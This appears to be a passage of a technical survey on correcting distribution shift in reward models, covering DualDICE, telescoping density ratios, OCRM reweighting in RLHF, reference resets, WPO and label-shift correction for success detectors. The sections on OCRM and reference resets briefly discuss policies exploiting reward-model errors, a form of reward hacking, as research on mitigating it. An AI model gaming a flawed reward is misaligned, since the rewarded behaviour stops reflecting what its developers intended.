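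For a success detector that judges single images, the weight of an image only has to reflect how much more often the new policy visits that state than the old one did, not the probability of the whole attempt. The two can differ because many different attempts can lead to the same state. For example, suppose the old policy passed an obstacle on the left half of the time and the new one does so 90% of the time, after which both put the cup on the same shelf. Attempts that passed on the left have a weight of 1.8 and the others have a weight of 0.2, but the image of the cup on the shelf is as common as before, so its visitation ratio is 1.

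If the new policy has already run, its images are unlabeled target inputs, and a classifier can use them to estimate the visitation ratio. The DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods are for cases where running the new policy would be costly or dangerous and developers have only logged steps from older policies. These methods estimate discounted frequencies, in which a visit at step t counts in proportion to γᵗ for some discount γ below 1. The frequencies obey the conservation rule that every visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from an earlier state. According to *GenDICE* (2020), an early method based on this rule required all the data to come from a single old policy with known action probabilities.

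Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed that requirement. They begin with the least-squares objective that uLSIF also uses, applied to a function x of states and actions:

½ · (average of x² over logged steps) − (average of x over the new policy's visits)

The minimizing x is the visitation ratio, but nobody has observed the new policy's visits. Nachum and colleagues therefore write x as a difference,

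x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · (average of ν(s′, a′))

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the new policy's action there. This has the form of a Bellman equation, the recursion that defines long-run value in reinforcement learning, with x in the place of the reward. When the discounted values of x are added up along an attempt, each −γν cancels the ν of the next step, and on average only ν at the start remains. The objective becomes

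½ · (average of x² over logged steps) − (1 − γ) · (average of ν at the start)

Minimizing the objective requires only logged steps, starting states and the new policy's choice of action in any state. The resulting x gives the density ratios.

For example, suppose a new policy reaches for a cup in its first step and then holds it forever, with γ = 0.9. The discounted frequencies are then 0.1 for reaching and 0.9 for holding. If the logged steps are half reaching and half holding, the ratios should be 0.2 and 1.8. The objective is lowest at ν = 16.4 for reaching and ν = 18 for holding. Subtracting γ times the next step's ν from each value gives the correct ratios, 16.4 − 0.9 · 18 = 0.2 and 18 − 0.9 · 18 = 1.8.

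In large or random environments, x contains an average over next states inside a square, so using a single observed next state gives a biased gradient. Nachum and colleagues solve this by training a second function against ν that converges to the ratio. This kind of two-sided training can lose its mathematical guarantees when both functions are neural networks. Chen and colleagues also report no standard way to choose the regularization strength.

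The logged data must also cover every state and action that the new policy visits, and the density ratio must be bounded. The recorded state must contain everything that affects the next one, which a single camera image often does not. A reward model that scores an entire video still needs the ratio for whole attempts, because visitation ratios ignore the order of events. DualDICE requires γ below 1, although *GenDICE* handles the undiscounted case. Nachum and colleagues tested DualDICE by estimating a policy's average reward, and it was more accurate than earlier estimators. They did not test it by training a reward model with the weights.

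### The density chasm

A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a density ratio that is wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose there are equal numbers of source and target inputs, and in some region the true odds that an input came from the target are a million to one, but the classifier's estimate is a billion to one. This error lowers the loss on target inputs there from about a millionth to about a billionth. Only a source input in the same region would reveal the error, and there is only about one for every million target inputs.

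Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They demonstrated it with two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier whose single parameter could represent the ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples from each curve, the estimate was still far off, and exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. In their experiments, classifiers generally became unreliable once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. At the 0.025 nats per token assumed earlier, a pair of 400-token responses reaches 20 nats.

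Their remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets. They blend each target sample with a source sample in gradually changing proportions, or, for discrete data, replace one part of the sample at a time. A classifier then compares each dataset with the next. These comparisons are hard enough to be informative, and the product of their ratios is the ratio between the two ends:

p₀/p₃ = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · (p₂/p₃)

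On the two bell curves, this gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier gave from 100,000. On Gaussian data with 320 dimensions, it correctly estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while a single classifier failed above 20. However, the errors of the separate ratios multiply, and each classifier must score inputs unlike its training data. Rhodes and colleagues found no harm from this mismatch but call for more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* replaces the chain of two-way classifiers with one multiclass classifier.

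Telescoping makes density ratios easier to estimate, but training a reward model with them still requires enough labeled examples. Importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) examples, so a divergence of 20 nats requires about 485 million labeled examples even if every ratio is exact. Weighting therefore usually becomes impractical well before the distributions are too far apart for classifiers to estimate the ratio accurately. A better ratio estimate is more useful for detecting that the target distribution is too far from the labeled data than for weighting the examples.

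Chen and colleagues reach a similar view for sequences in general. They describe most current methods as substitutes for the full trajectory ratio and recommend choosing among them based on what has gone wrong. Clipping or visitation ratios can help when the source covers the target thinly, but when it does not cover the target at all, they recommend narrowing the question or reporting a range of possible values. They warn against treating missing coverage as a variance problem, because clipping makes the numbers stable without adding the missing information. A least-squares fit will return a weight for a region the source does not cover, but only by extrapolation.

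Their survey lists long conversations as an open problem. The probabilities of users' replies cancel out of the ratio only if users still respond to the same history in the same way as before, which can't be confirmed from any policy's probabilities. The field also lacks a common standard for reporting overlap, and benchmarks almost never include the true ratios.

### Weighting toward several candidate policies

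*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Meta, applies classifier ratios to a learned reward. The aim is to choose the best of several ad-ranking policies before testing them on users. The reward is whether a user clicks on an ad, and the reward model predicts the probability of a click, not sales or anyone's judgment of quality. The logs contain no action probabilities, because auctions, filters and caches also affect which ad appears.

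Malmir and colleagues let every candidate policy choose ads for the logged users, which produces unlabeled target data. They then train a classifier to predict which policy chose a given ad for a given user. The classes have equal sizes, so the density ratio for a candidate is its predicted probability divided by that of the old policy. The weight is the average ratio over the candidates. If the classifier gives 0.2 to the old policy and 0.5 and 0.3 to two candidates, the ratios are 2.5 and 1.5 and the weight is 2. They clip the weights, train one reward model on the weighted clicks, and rank the candidates by the model's average prediction for the ads each candidate chose.

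The experiment consisted of 350 simulated trials with up to six candidates each. The table gives the share of trials in which each method picked the best candidate, followed by the average error in the candidates' estimated values. The estimates in the last two rows are "doubly robust" because they add the weighted average of the reward model's errors on logged ads to the model's prediction.

| Method | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
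|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 67%, 7.20% | 87%, 2.58% | 96%, 1.59% |
| Weighted toward the mixture | 81%, 2.65% | 91%, 1.94% | 98%, 1.86% |
| One weighted model per candidate | 75%, 3.61% | 83%, 2.80% | 90%, 2.32% |
| Unweighted, with correction | 82%, 2.64% | 93%, 0.70% | 100%, 0.30% |
| Weighted toward the mixture, with correction | 90%, 1.71% | 95%, 0.43% | 99%, 0.21% |

Weighting helped most where policy overlap was lowest, but correcting an unweighted model's estimates worked as well there as training with weights. The shared model also beat separate models for each candidate, probably because averaging the ratios makes the weights less extreme. The simulation favors weighting because its labels are exact expected rewards, so large weights don't amplify label noise, and because its reward model is a small network with 64 hidden units, which leaves more misspecification for weights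 to correct.

The gain was smaller on Meta's own traffic, where an online test had measured the click rates of five candidates. Across 50 random subsamples, the weighted model picked the best candidate 40% of the time, compared with 36% for the unweighted model and 20% for guessing. Weighting reduced the error in the estimated values from 14.1% to 11.6%. With the correction, the error was about 2% with or without weighted training. The candidates were nearly tied, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that this set should be tested online.

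*Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation* (Radwan, Bhattacharjee et al., 2024), an earlier study by the same group, weighted examples by |w − 1| plus a term for disagreement between the candidates. The first term gives an ad that a candidate never shows the same weight as one it shows twice as often, which makes sense for estimating the difference between two policies but not for minimizing the target loss. In one completed test with seven variants, the weighting made the ratio of predicted to actual improvement 17.6% more consistent across variants. Both studies used the reward model only to rank finished policies. Training a policy on the model's score would exploit its errors far more.

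### Checking the estimated weights

The effective sample size is the usual first check. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value is ambiguous. Malmir and colleagues hid the ad features from their classifier, leaving only the users, who are the same under every policy. The effective sample size rose from 59% of the data to 100%, as if the policies overlapped perfectly, while the weighted model's success at picking the best candidate fell from 90% to 84%. The classifier's accuracy on held-out data also fell, so developers should check both measures. However, a high effective sample size with low accuracy can mean either that the policies really are similar or that the classifier lacks the relevant features.

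Comparing weighted source means with target means tests the ratio more directly. With correct weights, the two are equal for any feature, apart from sampling error. In the 100 pairs, yes-or-no questions should make up 80% of the total weight. Other useful features include response length, language, camera position and the reward model's own score. Some should be features that the estimator did not use, since kernel mean matching is designed to match the means of the features it uses. Sampling error can be large. With an effective sample size of 15, a share of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points. The average weight should also be close to 1.

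Calibration matters because the formula uses the classifier's probability, not just its decision. Among held-out inputs with a predicted probability near 0.9, about 90% should come from the target. Malmir and colleagues found that omitting the calibration step made little difference in the simulation. However, their classifier was small and trained for only four epochs, and larger networks are often overconfident. An average calibration error can also hide errors at the highest predicted probabilities, where the weights are largest. If the group with the highest probabilities contains 400 target inputs and 4 source inputs, its ratio depends on those four source inputs and has a standard error of about 50%.

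## Reweighting preference data as a language model is trained

When only a language model's policy has changed, the density ratio does not have to be estimated, so this should be the easiest case for applying importance weights to a reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) applied them in this case in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, OCRM, retrains the reward model several times as the policy changes, each time on the original labeled pairs with new weights.

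### Why more labels may not help

OCRM addresses the misspecified case, in which the best reward-model parameters for the first policy's responses, θ₁, generally differ from the best ones for the current policy's responses, θ*. Ordinary RLHF still uses an estimate of θ₁ to decide which of the current policy's responses to reinforce. This makes the direction of each policy update slightly wrong, and neither more labels from the first policy nor more reinforcement learning removes the error. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The final policy may be optimal for θ₁ but worse than the optimal policy for θ*.

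Weighted training removes this inconsistency in the reward model. As the number of labeled pairs grows, the model's loss on the current policy's responses approaches the lowest that any parameters can achieve. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the final policy will be optimal. They also don't establish how much worse unweighted training is. They derive an upper limit on the gap between unweighted and weighted reward models that stays above zero even with infinite data, but the gap itself could still be zero.

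In a small experiment that shows the mechanism, the policy chose points in a square, and the true reward was a bumpy surface with many peaks. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too few to represent that surface. Standard training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as the policy left the area where the reward model ranked points correctly. Retraining the reward model with unflattened weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The conditions were ideal for weighting because there were only two dimensions, there was plenty of overlap, and the model was badly misspecified.

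### The retraining loop

For language models, OCRM works as follows:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the initial policy, label them, and train a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on that reward model for 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Compute the probability of every labeled response under the initial and current policies, and convert these into one weight per pair.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same labeled pairs with the new weights.
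5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset parts of the training algorithm, and return to step 2.

"Two rounds" therefore means one reweighted reward model, and "three rounds" means two. The training algorithm is usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits the size of each policy change and uses a second network, the value network, to predict the reward a response will earn. The reset in step 5 clears the optimizer's running averages. It also clears the value network, because that network learned to predict rewards from the old reward model.

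The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately. After reweighting, the reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, so the KL reference should move from the initial policy to the current one.

The theory requires a new reward model after every policy update, which would take too much computation. With 100,000 responses per round, the extra time is modest. On eight GPUs, computing the weights took about 10 minutes and retraining took 42, and three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. Surprisingly, retraining more often made the results worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama suspect the cause is the value network, which is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

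### Results with a gold reward model

The main task was summarizing Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled the 278,496 training pairs and later judged whether the trained policy's summaries beat reference summaries. The experiment with Pythia 1B, a small open language model, ran three times, each with a new initial policy and a new set of labeled pairs. On average, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons, while OCRM won 71.4% after two rounds and 73.6% after three. The standard deviations across runs were between 1.7 and 2.9 points. PPO and three-round OCRM both trained on 300,000 responses, so longer policy training doesn't explain the gain.

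| Task and model | Initial policy | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (three runs) | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
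| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Every row after the first comes from a single run. The largest gain, 28 points on Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline, since PPO did much worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia 1B. On the chatbot task, which used short requests and answers of at most 106 tokens, three rounds gained only 3 to 4 points.

In another check, GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the gold reward model as both labeler and judge. Pythia 1B won 57.0% of comparisons after PPO, 62.9% after two rounds of OCRM and 70.4% after three. The benefit is therefore not limited to one gold model, although in both setups the judge shares any biases of the labeler. Extending one summarization run to five rounds raised its win rate from 71.7% to 74.9%, with most of the increase in the fourth round. The policies' answers also became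 slightly less varied. Twenty answers to the same chatbot request had about 11.9 distinct meanings after PPO and 11.3 after three rounds of OCRM.

### How much the weights contribute

OCRM clearly beats PPO in these experiments, but it changes several things at once, and the weights may be the least important of them. The language experiments raise each weight to the power 0.001, which flattens the weights so much that the reward model trains on almost the same loss as it would without them. If the log ratios of two labeled pairs differ by 100 nats, their exact weights differ by a factor of about 10⁴³, but their flattened weights differ by about 10%. The method also uses relative weights with a 10% share for the current policy, which caps each weight at 10 before flattening and 1.0023 after. Even if the log ratios had a standard deviation of 100 nats, the effective sample size would be about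 99% of the data.

Such strong flattening makes sense because training with the exact weights would be infeasible. In plots of these runs, the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy reaches tens of nats. At 40 nats, by the exp(KL) rule of thumb, the exact weights would require over 10¹⁷ labeled responses.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama defend their weights with a test of different exponents on Pythia 1B, in which every setting beat PPO's win rate of 64.4%. The table gives the results without relative weights, for two rounds and one run each. With relative weights added at an exponent of 0.001, the win rate was 74.4%, almost the same as without them.

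| Exponent | Weight ratio for a 100-nat difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20.1 | 72.2% |

These results show that the whole procedure works across a wide range of exponents. They don't show that the weights cause the gain, because every OCRM run also moves the KL reference and resets the value network, while the PPO run does neither. If the weights were responsible, the win rate should depend on how strong they are. But when the exponent rises from 0.001 to 0.03, a 10% difference between weights becomes a factor of 20, and the win rate stays about the same. The win rates at 0.001 and 0.003 differ by 4.3 points even though both exponents give mild weights, so that difference is probably ordinary variation between runs.

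An ablation, which adds or removes one part of a method at a time, supports the same conclusion. In a single run on Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting the value network and optimizer gave 60.0%, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The moved reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three rounds. The remaining 4.2 points are about as large as the unexplained difference between the exponents 0.001 and 0.003.

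The paper lacks the decisive comparison, a run that retrains the reward model on the same pairs with equal weights. Retraining alone could help, because a second reward model trained on the examples in a different random order makes somewhat different mistakes. A policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may gain less from them under the second. The last few points could come from retraining alone, from chance or from the weights. The weights seem the least likely source because they barely vary.

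Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama also remark that, for responses of 106 tokens, an exponent of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the token ratios, and they suggest this as a guideline. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens has an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.0094, which is about nine times as large. For the 212 tokens of a pair, the exponent would be about 0.0047. An exponent of 0.001 corresponds to a text of 1,000 tokens. Approximating the geometric mean may still be a sensible guideline, and the run with an exponent of 0.01 comes close to following it, but the main experiments did not.

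Two further tests support OCRM as a whole. Weakening the KL penalty improved PPO, but not to OCRM's level, so moving the reference does more than relax the penalty. OCRM also kept its advantage over PPO with fewer labeled pairs, when variance from the weights might hurt performance. However, weights this close to equal add hardly any variance, so that result is little evidence of how less flattened weights would perform.

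### Moving the KL reference without reweighting

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) later tested the moved reference by itself, keeping the reward model fixed, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used the same summarization task, gold reward model and number of labeled pairs as the earlier study. They trained each policy with GRPO and periodically replaced the KL reference with the current policy, typically every 200 gradient steps. They call these replacements reference resets and identify them with the moved-reference ablation of OCRM.

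| Model | GRPO | GRPO with resets | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 89.6% |

On both Pythia models, resets without any reweighting did at least as well as OCRM. The tuned GRPO baseline for Pythia 2.8B was 21 points above the earlier study's PPO baseline, which confirms that poor PPO training accounted for much of the 28-point gain there. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, however, resets brought no gain, while OCRM scored 9 points above PPO. This single run is now the best evidence that the retrained reward model adds a benefit. The two studies used different training algorithms, training lengths and penalty strengths, so small differences between their columns mean little.

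In theory, resets should do nothing that a weaker penalty can't. The best policy after one round is proportional to π₁ · exp(r/β), where π₁ is the initial policy. A second round starts from that policy and multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds the result is

π₁ · exp(k · r/β)

This is also the best policy for a single round with the penalty β/k. In practice, though, Ackermann and colleagues found that neither a smaller penalty nor one that shrank as β/k worked as well as the resets.

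They looked for the explanation in the reward model's accuracy. During training they sampled new pairs from the current policy, had the gold model label them, and measured the training reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on them. In each round the reward rose quickly and leveled off. If training continued past that point, the policy's gradients shrank, its reward became less sensitive to small changes in its parameters, and the reward model's loss fell. On this account, the policy settles into a region where the fixed reward model is more accurate, and moving the reference policy there keeps it in that region for the next round. Longer rounds should then help, as they did both here and in the OCRM experiments.

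This reverses the logic of importance weighting, which adapts the reward model to the policy's current outputs. The mathematical argument behind this account assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, but the first assumption holds for text only by analogy. A reward model can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, where small gradients would wrongly suggest that it is accurate.

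### Weighting without a separate reward model

OCRM is the only method in this section that trains an explicit reward model on reweighted language preferences. Its closest relatives build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy straight from labeled pairs. DPO takes the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

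The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), and no other network scores its responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that this implicit reward does worse than an explicit reward model under distribution shift. Weights that improve a DPO policy may therefore do little to improve an explicit reward model, which is already more robust.

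DPO usually trains on responses that other models wrote. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the product of two weights, one for each response. A response's weight is the geometric mean of the current policy's probabilities for its tokens, which normalizes for length. Pairs that the policy is more likely to generate therefore count for more. The policy's probabilities are already computed at each training step, so the weights require no extra forward passes.

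To justify these weights, Zhou and colleagues imagine sampling endless pairs from the current policy and keeping only those in the labeled dataset. Each labeled pair would then appear in proportion to its probability under the policy. An importance weight, by contrast, also divides by the source probability. Suppose 90% of the labeled responses are short and 10% are long, the current policy writes each kind half the time, and each kind has the same number of equally likely responses. Every response then has the same probability under the policy, so weighting by that probability leaves 90% of the total weight on short responses. Importance weighting gives each short response a weight of 0.56 and each long one a weight of 5, which restores the even split. As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama point out, the two weightings match only if the source policy is uniform, but leaving out the denominator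 is reasonable when nobody knows the source's probabilities.

Another drawback of policy probabilities is that they depend on how predictable the text is. A token has a probability of 0.5 where two words are equally likely and 0.01 where a hundred are, even if the policy wrote both tokens. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. The result is 1 in both examples.

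The weights improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in tests with five random seeds. On this benchmark, a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rates given here are corrected for answer length. With labeled responses from other models, WPO raised the win rate of Mistral 7B from 20.6% to 24.4% and that of Llama 3 8B from 28.2% to 33.8%. Without the correction for predictability, WPO's win rate for Mistral fell to 22.0%. When the dataset also included the initial policy's own responses, the gain for Llama shrank from 5.6 to 1.6 points, as expected if the gap between source and policy had narrowed, but the gain for Mistral stayed at about 4 points.

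A further test casts doubt on covariate shift as the explanation. Correcting for covariate shift would require weighting each pair by the probabilities of both responses, but weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well. Weighting by the chosen response alone did worse, and in most settings worse than plain DPO. These results fit a simpler explanation, that DPO gains more from suppressing bad responses the policy is likely to write than ones it would never produce.

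The OCRM experiments included WPO as a baseline, using only the simplest form of its weights. WPO beat DPO in three of the six combinations of task and model and lost in the other three, including both chatbot tests. The paper's text nevertheless describes the improvement over DPO as consistent. In the most thoroughly tested case, which used summaries by Pythia 1B over three runs, WPO won 47.0% of comparisons and DPO won 43.7%, both far below PPO.

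*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (NeurIPS 2025) addresses the decline that DPO and similar methods often show in long training runs. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but the labeled pairs constrain the policy only on the responses they contain, so the policy can lower its loss while shifting probability toward poor responses that appear in no pair. The proposed method multiplies the loss by an importance ratio that accounts for the reference policy's distribution, and clips the ratio at a maximum to limit variance. It helps most when a weak KL constraint lets the policy move furthest. Like any weighting, it can't directly penalize a bad response that appears in no pair.

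A different kind of shift concerned Lodkaew et al. (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*. Their method, IW-DPO, adjusts for differences between the training data and the conditions in which people will use the model. The prompts, the responses and the preference labels may all change together, and the method does not need to be told which. Their poster on the method describes three simulated cases:

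- The training data mix harmful and harmless responses, and the test data contain only harmless ones.
- The training questions mix science with science fiction, and the test concerns science.
- The training labels mix American and Indian cultural preferences, and the test uses Indian ones.

The win rate improved more in the first two cases than in the cultural case, which is harder in principle because the labeling rule itself changes. Weighting can then favor the right labels only with some evidence of the target's rule, such as a few labeled examples from the target. In all three cases, the training data contained some examples of the target kind, so weighting could emphasize them.

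### When exponential weights help a network learn

The arguments so far treat weighting as a way to choose the best parameters for a given network. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) show in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that weights can also affect which features a network discovers. They study a mathematical model in which each input is a random vector with d independent Gaussian coordinates. The true reward depends only on u, the input's position along one hidden direction. The reward model is a two-layer network that must first find this direction and then learn how the reward varies along it.

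Each training example has a noisy reward y and a weight of exp(y/β). This weight has the same form as the density ratio of the optimal KL-penalized policy, which is proportional to exp(r/β). The parameter β acts as a temperature, so lowering it concentrates the weight on the examples with the highest rewards and raising it evens out the weights.

The benefit is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the reward is −u⁴ + 6u² − 3, which has two equal peaks at u = ±√3. For Gaussian inputs, this reward has no correlation with u, u² or u³, so a network that starts with random directions gets almost no hint about which one matters. Finding the hidden direction by ordinary online training takes a number of samples on the order of d³. With exponential weights, the first updates depend on

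y · exp(y/β) = y + y²/β + …

The squared reward does correlate with u², and this stronger signal reduces the requirement to the order of d · β². If d is 1,000 and β is 1, the requirement falls from about a billion to about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Other changes to training, such as transforming the labels, can achieve the same reduction.

The temperature must stay above a fixed threshold while the network is finding the direction, because otherwise a few misleading examples with high rewards dominate. But if the temperature is too high, the helpful term y²/β shrinks. OCRM is near that extreme, because raising exp(r/β) to the power 0.001 is the same as multiplying the temperature by 1,000. In the example above, this would require about a million times as many samples. A language reward model also starts from a pretrained network that already has many useful features,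 so this effect helps it less than it helps a network with random weights.

Once the network has found the direction, Higuchi and colleagues freeze the first layer, fit the second with weighted regression, and evaluate the policy that the learned reward produces. A lower temperature shifts the policy further toward high rewards, but it also magnifies the reward model's errors. Their bound on the loss in true reward has one term for the network's inability to represent the reward and another for the finite number of labels. With ordinary rounded peaks like those in the example, halving the temperature multiplies the first term by about 3.4 and the second by about 2.6. The second term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so offsetting its increase takes about 45 times as many labels. Another factor, which measures how well the weighted data cover the policies involved,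 may also change.

These figures assume that the weights come from the observed rewards, but in practice a learned proxy often sets them. In OCRM, for example, the weights come from a policy trained on the previous reward model. If the proxy gives its highest scores to a small region, that region receives most of the weight, whether or not the scores are right. The limit then worsens faster as the temperature falls, and how much faster depends on the number of input directions the network uses. With ten directions, halving the temperature could require up to 16,000 times as many labels to offset the increase in the second term.

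These are upper limits, and the actual losses may be much smaller. The analysis also uses numerical rewards rather than comparisons between responses. It suggests choosing the two temperatures separately, using a moderate one while the network learns its features and then a deployment temperature no lower than the labeled data can support.

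## Label shift in learned success detectors

Label shift occurs when the main difference between a success detector's training data and the attempts it later scores is how often the robot succeeds. Correcting it requires only the new success rate, while correcting covariate shift requires a density ratio for every input.

### The same detector at different success rates

Suppose a detector flags 90% of successful attempts as successes (its true-positive rate) and 5% of failed ones (its false-positive rate). If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, it flags 450 successes and 25 failures, so 94.7% of its flags are correct. If only 2% succeed, as often happens early in training, it flags 18 successes and 49 failures, so 26.9% of its flags are correct. The detector's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both cases, but the second case has many more failures that it can wrongly flag.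 In the second case, a system that saved the flagged attempts as good examples would save mostly failures.

A success detector's rejections become less reliable as the policy improves. When half the attempts succeed, 9.5% of those the detector rejects are successes. When 80% succeed, that share rises to 30%.

### Correcting the odds

Many detectors output a probability, which developers can correct with Bayes' rule. For an image x,

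odds of success given x = [P(success) / P(failure)] · [p(x | success) / p(x | failure)]

Under label shift, successes and failures each look as they did before, so the second factor stays the same. Only the first one changes, which gives

new odds = old odds · (odds of success in the target) / (odds of success in the source)

In the earlier example, where the share of successes rises from one-third to 80%, the odds of success rise from 0.5 to 4. The correction therefore multiplies the detector's odds by 8, which raises its output for the blurry image from 0.33 to 0.80. For a detector trained on equal numbers of successes and failures but used at a success rate of 2%, the correction lowers an output of 0.90 to 0.16, and only images with an uncorrected output above 0.98 are more likely to be successes than failures.

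The source share must be the share of successes in the batches used to train the detector. If each batch contained equal numbers of successes and failures, the source share is 50%, regardless of the share in the full dataset. A general vision-language model used without fine-tuning has no known source share, so developers would first have to calibrate it on labeled attempts.

Raising the decision threshold is a rougher version of the same correction. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot-learning method, the reward model classified too many failed attempts as successes when it gave only a yes-or-no answer. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced these false positives. For a calibrated detector trained on balanced data, 0.8 is the right threshold when 20% of attempts succeed.

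Developers can also retrain the detector with importance weights, which take only two values under label shift. If successes make up one-third of the training data but 80% of the target data, each success gets a weight of 2.4 and each failure a weight of 0.3. With 1,500 success and 3,000 failure images, the effective sample size is about 2,270, so variance is much less of a problem than for long responses. But a large network that fits all its training labels may hardly respond to the importance weights. Correcting the odds changes the network's outputs directly and needs no retraining.

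### Estimating the new success rate without labels

The detector's own verdicts on unlabeled attempts can reveal the new success rate s. With the error rates above, the share of flagged attempts is

flagged share = 0.90 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.85 · s

and therefore

s = (flagged share − 0.05) / 0.85

If the detector flags 30.5% of attempts, the estimated success rate is 30%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) analyzes this method for any number of classes. The method inverts the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. The classifier may be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its matrix is invertible. With two classes, this only requires the true-positive and false-positive rates to differ. The source must also contain every label that occurs in the target, and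 label shift must be the only change.

The correction also divides sampling error in the flagged share by 0.85. With 500 unlabeled attempts, the standard error of the 30% estimate is about 2.4 points. For a weak detector with true-positive and false-positive rates of 0.60 and 0.50, the divisor is 0.10 and the standard error rises to 22 points. Errors in the measured rates matter most when successes are rare. If the false-positive rate is really 0.07, a true success rate of 2% gives an estimate of 4.3%. Even with 400 labeled failures, the standard error of the measured false-positive rate is about one point.

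Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the detector's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Their method is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct the probability of every unlabeled attempt, using the current estimate of the success rate.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

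Suppose the detector outputs only two values, 0.947 for attempts it flags as successes and 0.095 for the rest, and these probabilities are correct when 50% of attempts succeed. If it flags 30.5% of new attempts, EM's estimate of the success rate starts at 50%, falls to 35.5%, 31.5% and 30.4%, and settles at 30%. With only two output values, the two methods agree. A detector with graded outputs gives EM more information, but the outputs must be reasonably well calibrated. At the extreme, if a network outputs only 0 and 1, EM can't correct anything and returns the share of attempts flagged.

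Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, with a small network trained on 500 examples of each class. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods gave estimates too close to the training share of 50%. The confusion matrix likely did so because it was measured on the training set, where a network makes fewer errors than on new data. The corrections still improved accuracy. At a share of 10%, EM raised it from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share.

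### What the correction changes in policy training

Multiplying all the odds by the same number does not change the ranking of the attempts, so best-of-n selection picks the same attempt with or without the correction. If the reward is a yes-or-no verdict, a policy with success rate s earns 0.05 + 0.85 · s on average, which increases with s. Training therefore still favors the right behavior at a success rate of 2%, even though most positive rewards go to failures. The false positives add noise and slow training.

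The correction matters more when the reward is the probability itself. For example, a detector trained on balanced data might give one kind of attempt 0.50 every time, and another kind 0.95 half the time and 0.02 otherwise. The averages are 0.50 and 0.485, so training would slightly favor the first kind. After correction for a success rate of 2%, the averages are 0.02 and 0.14, and the second kind is clearly better. The correction also matters for filtering data, reporting success rates and deciding when to stop training.

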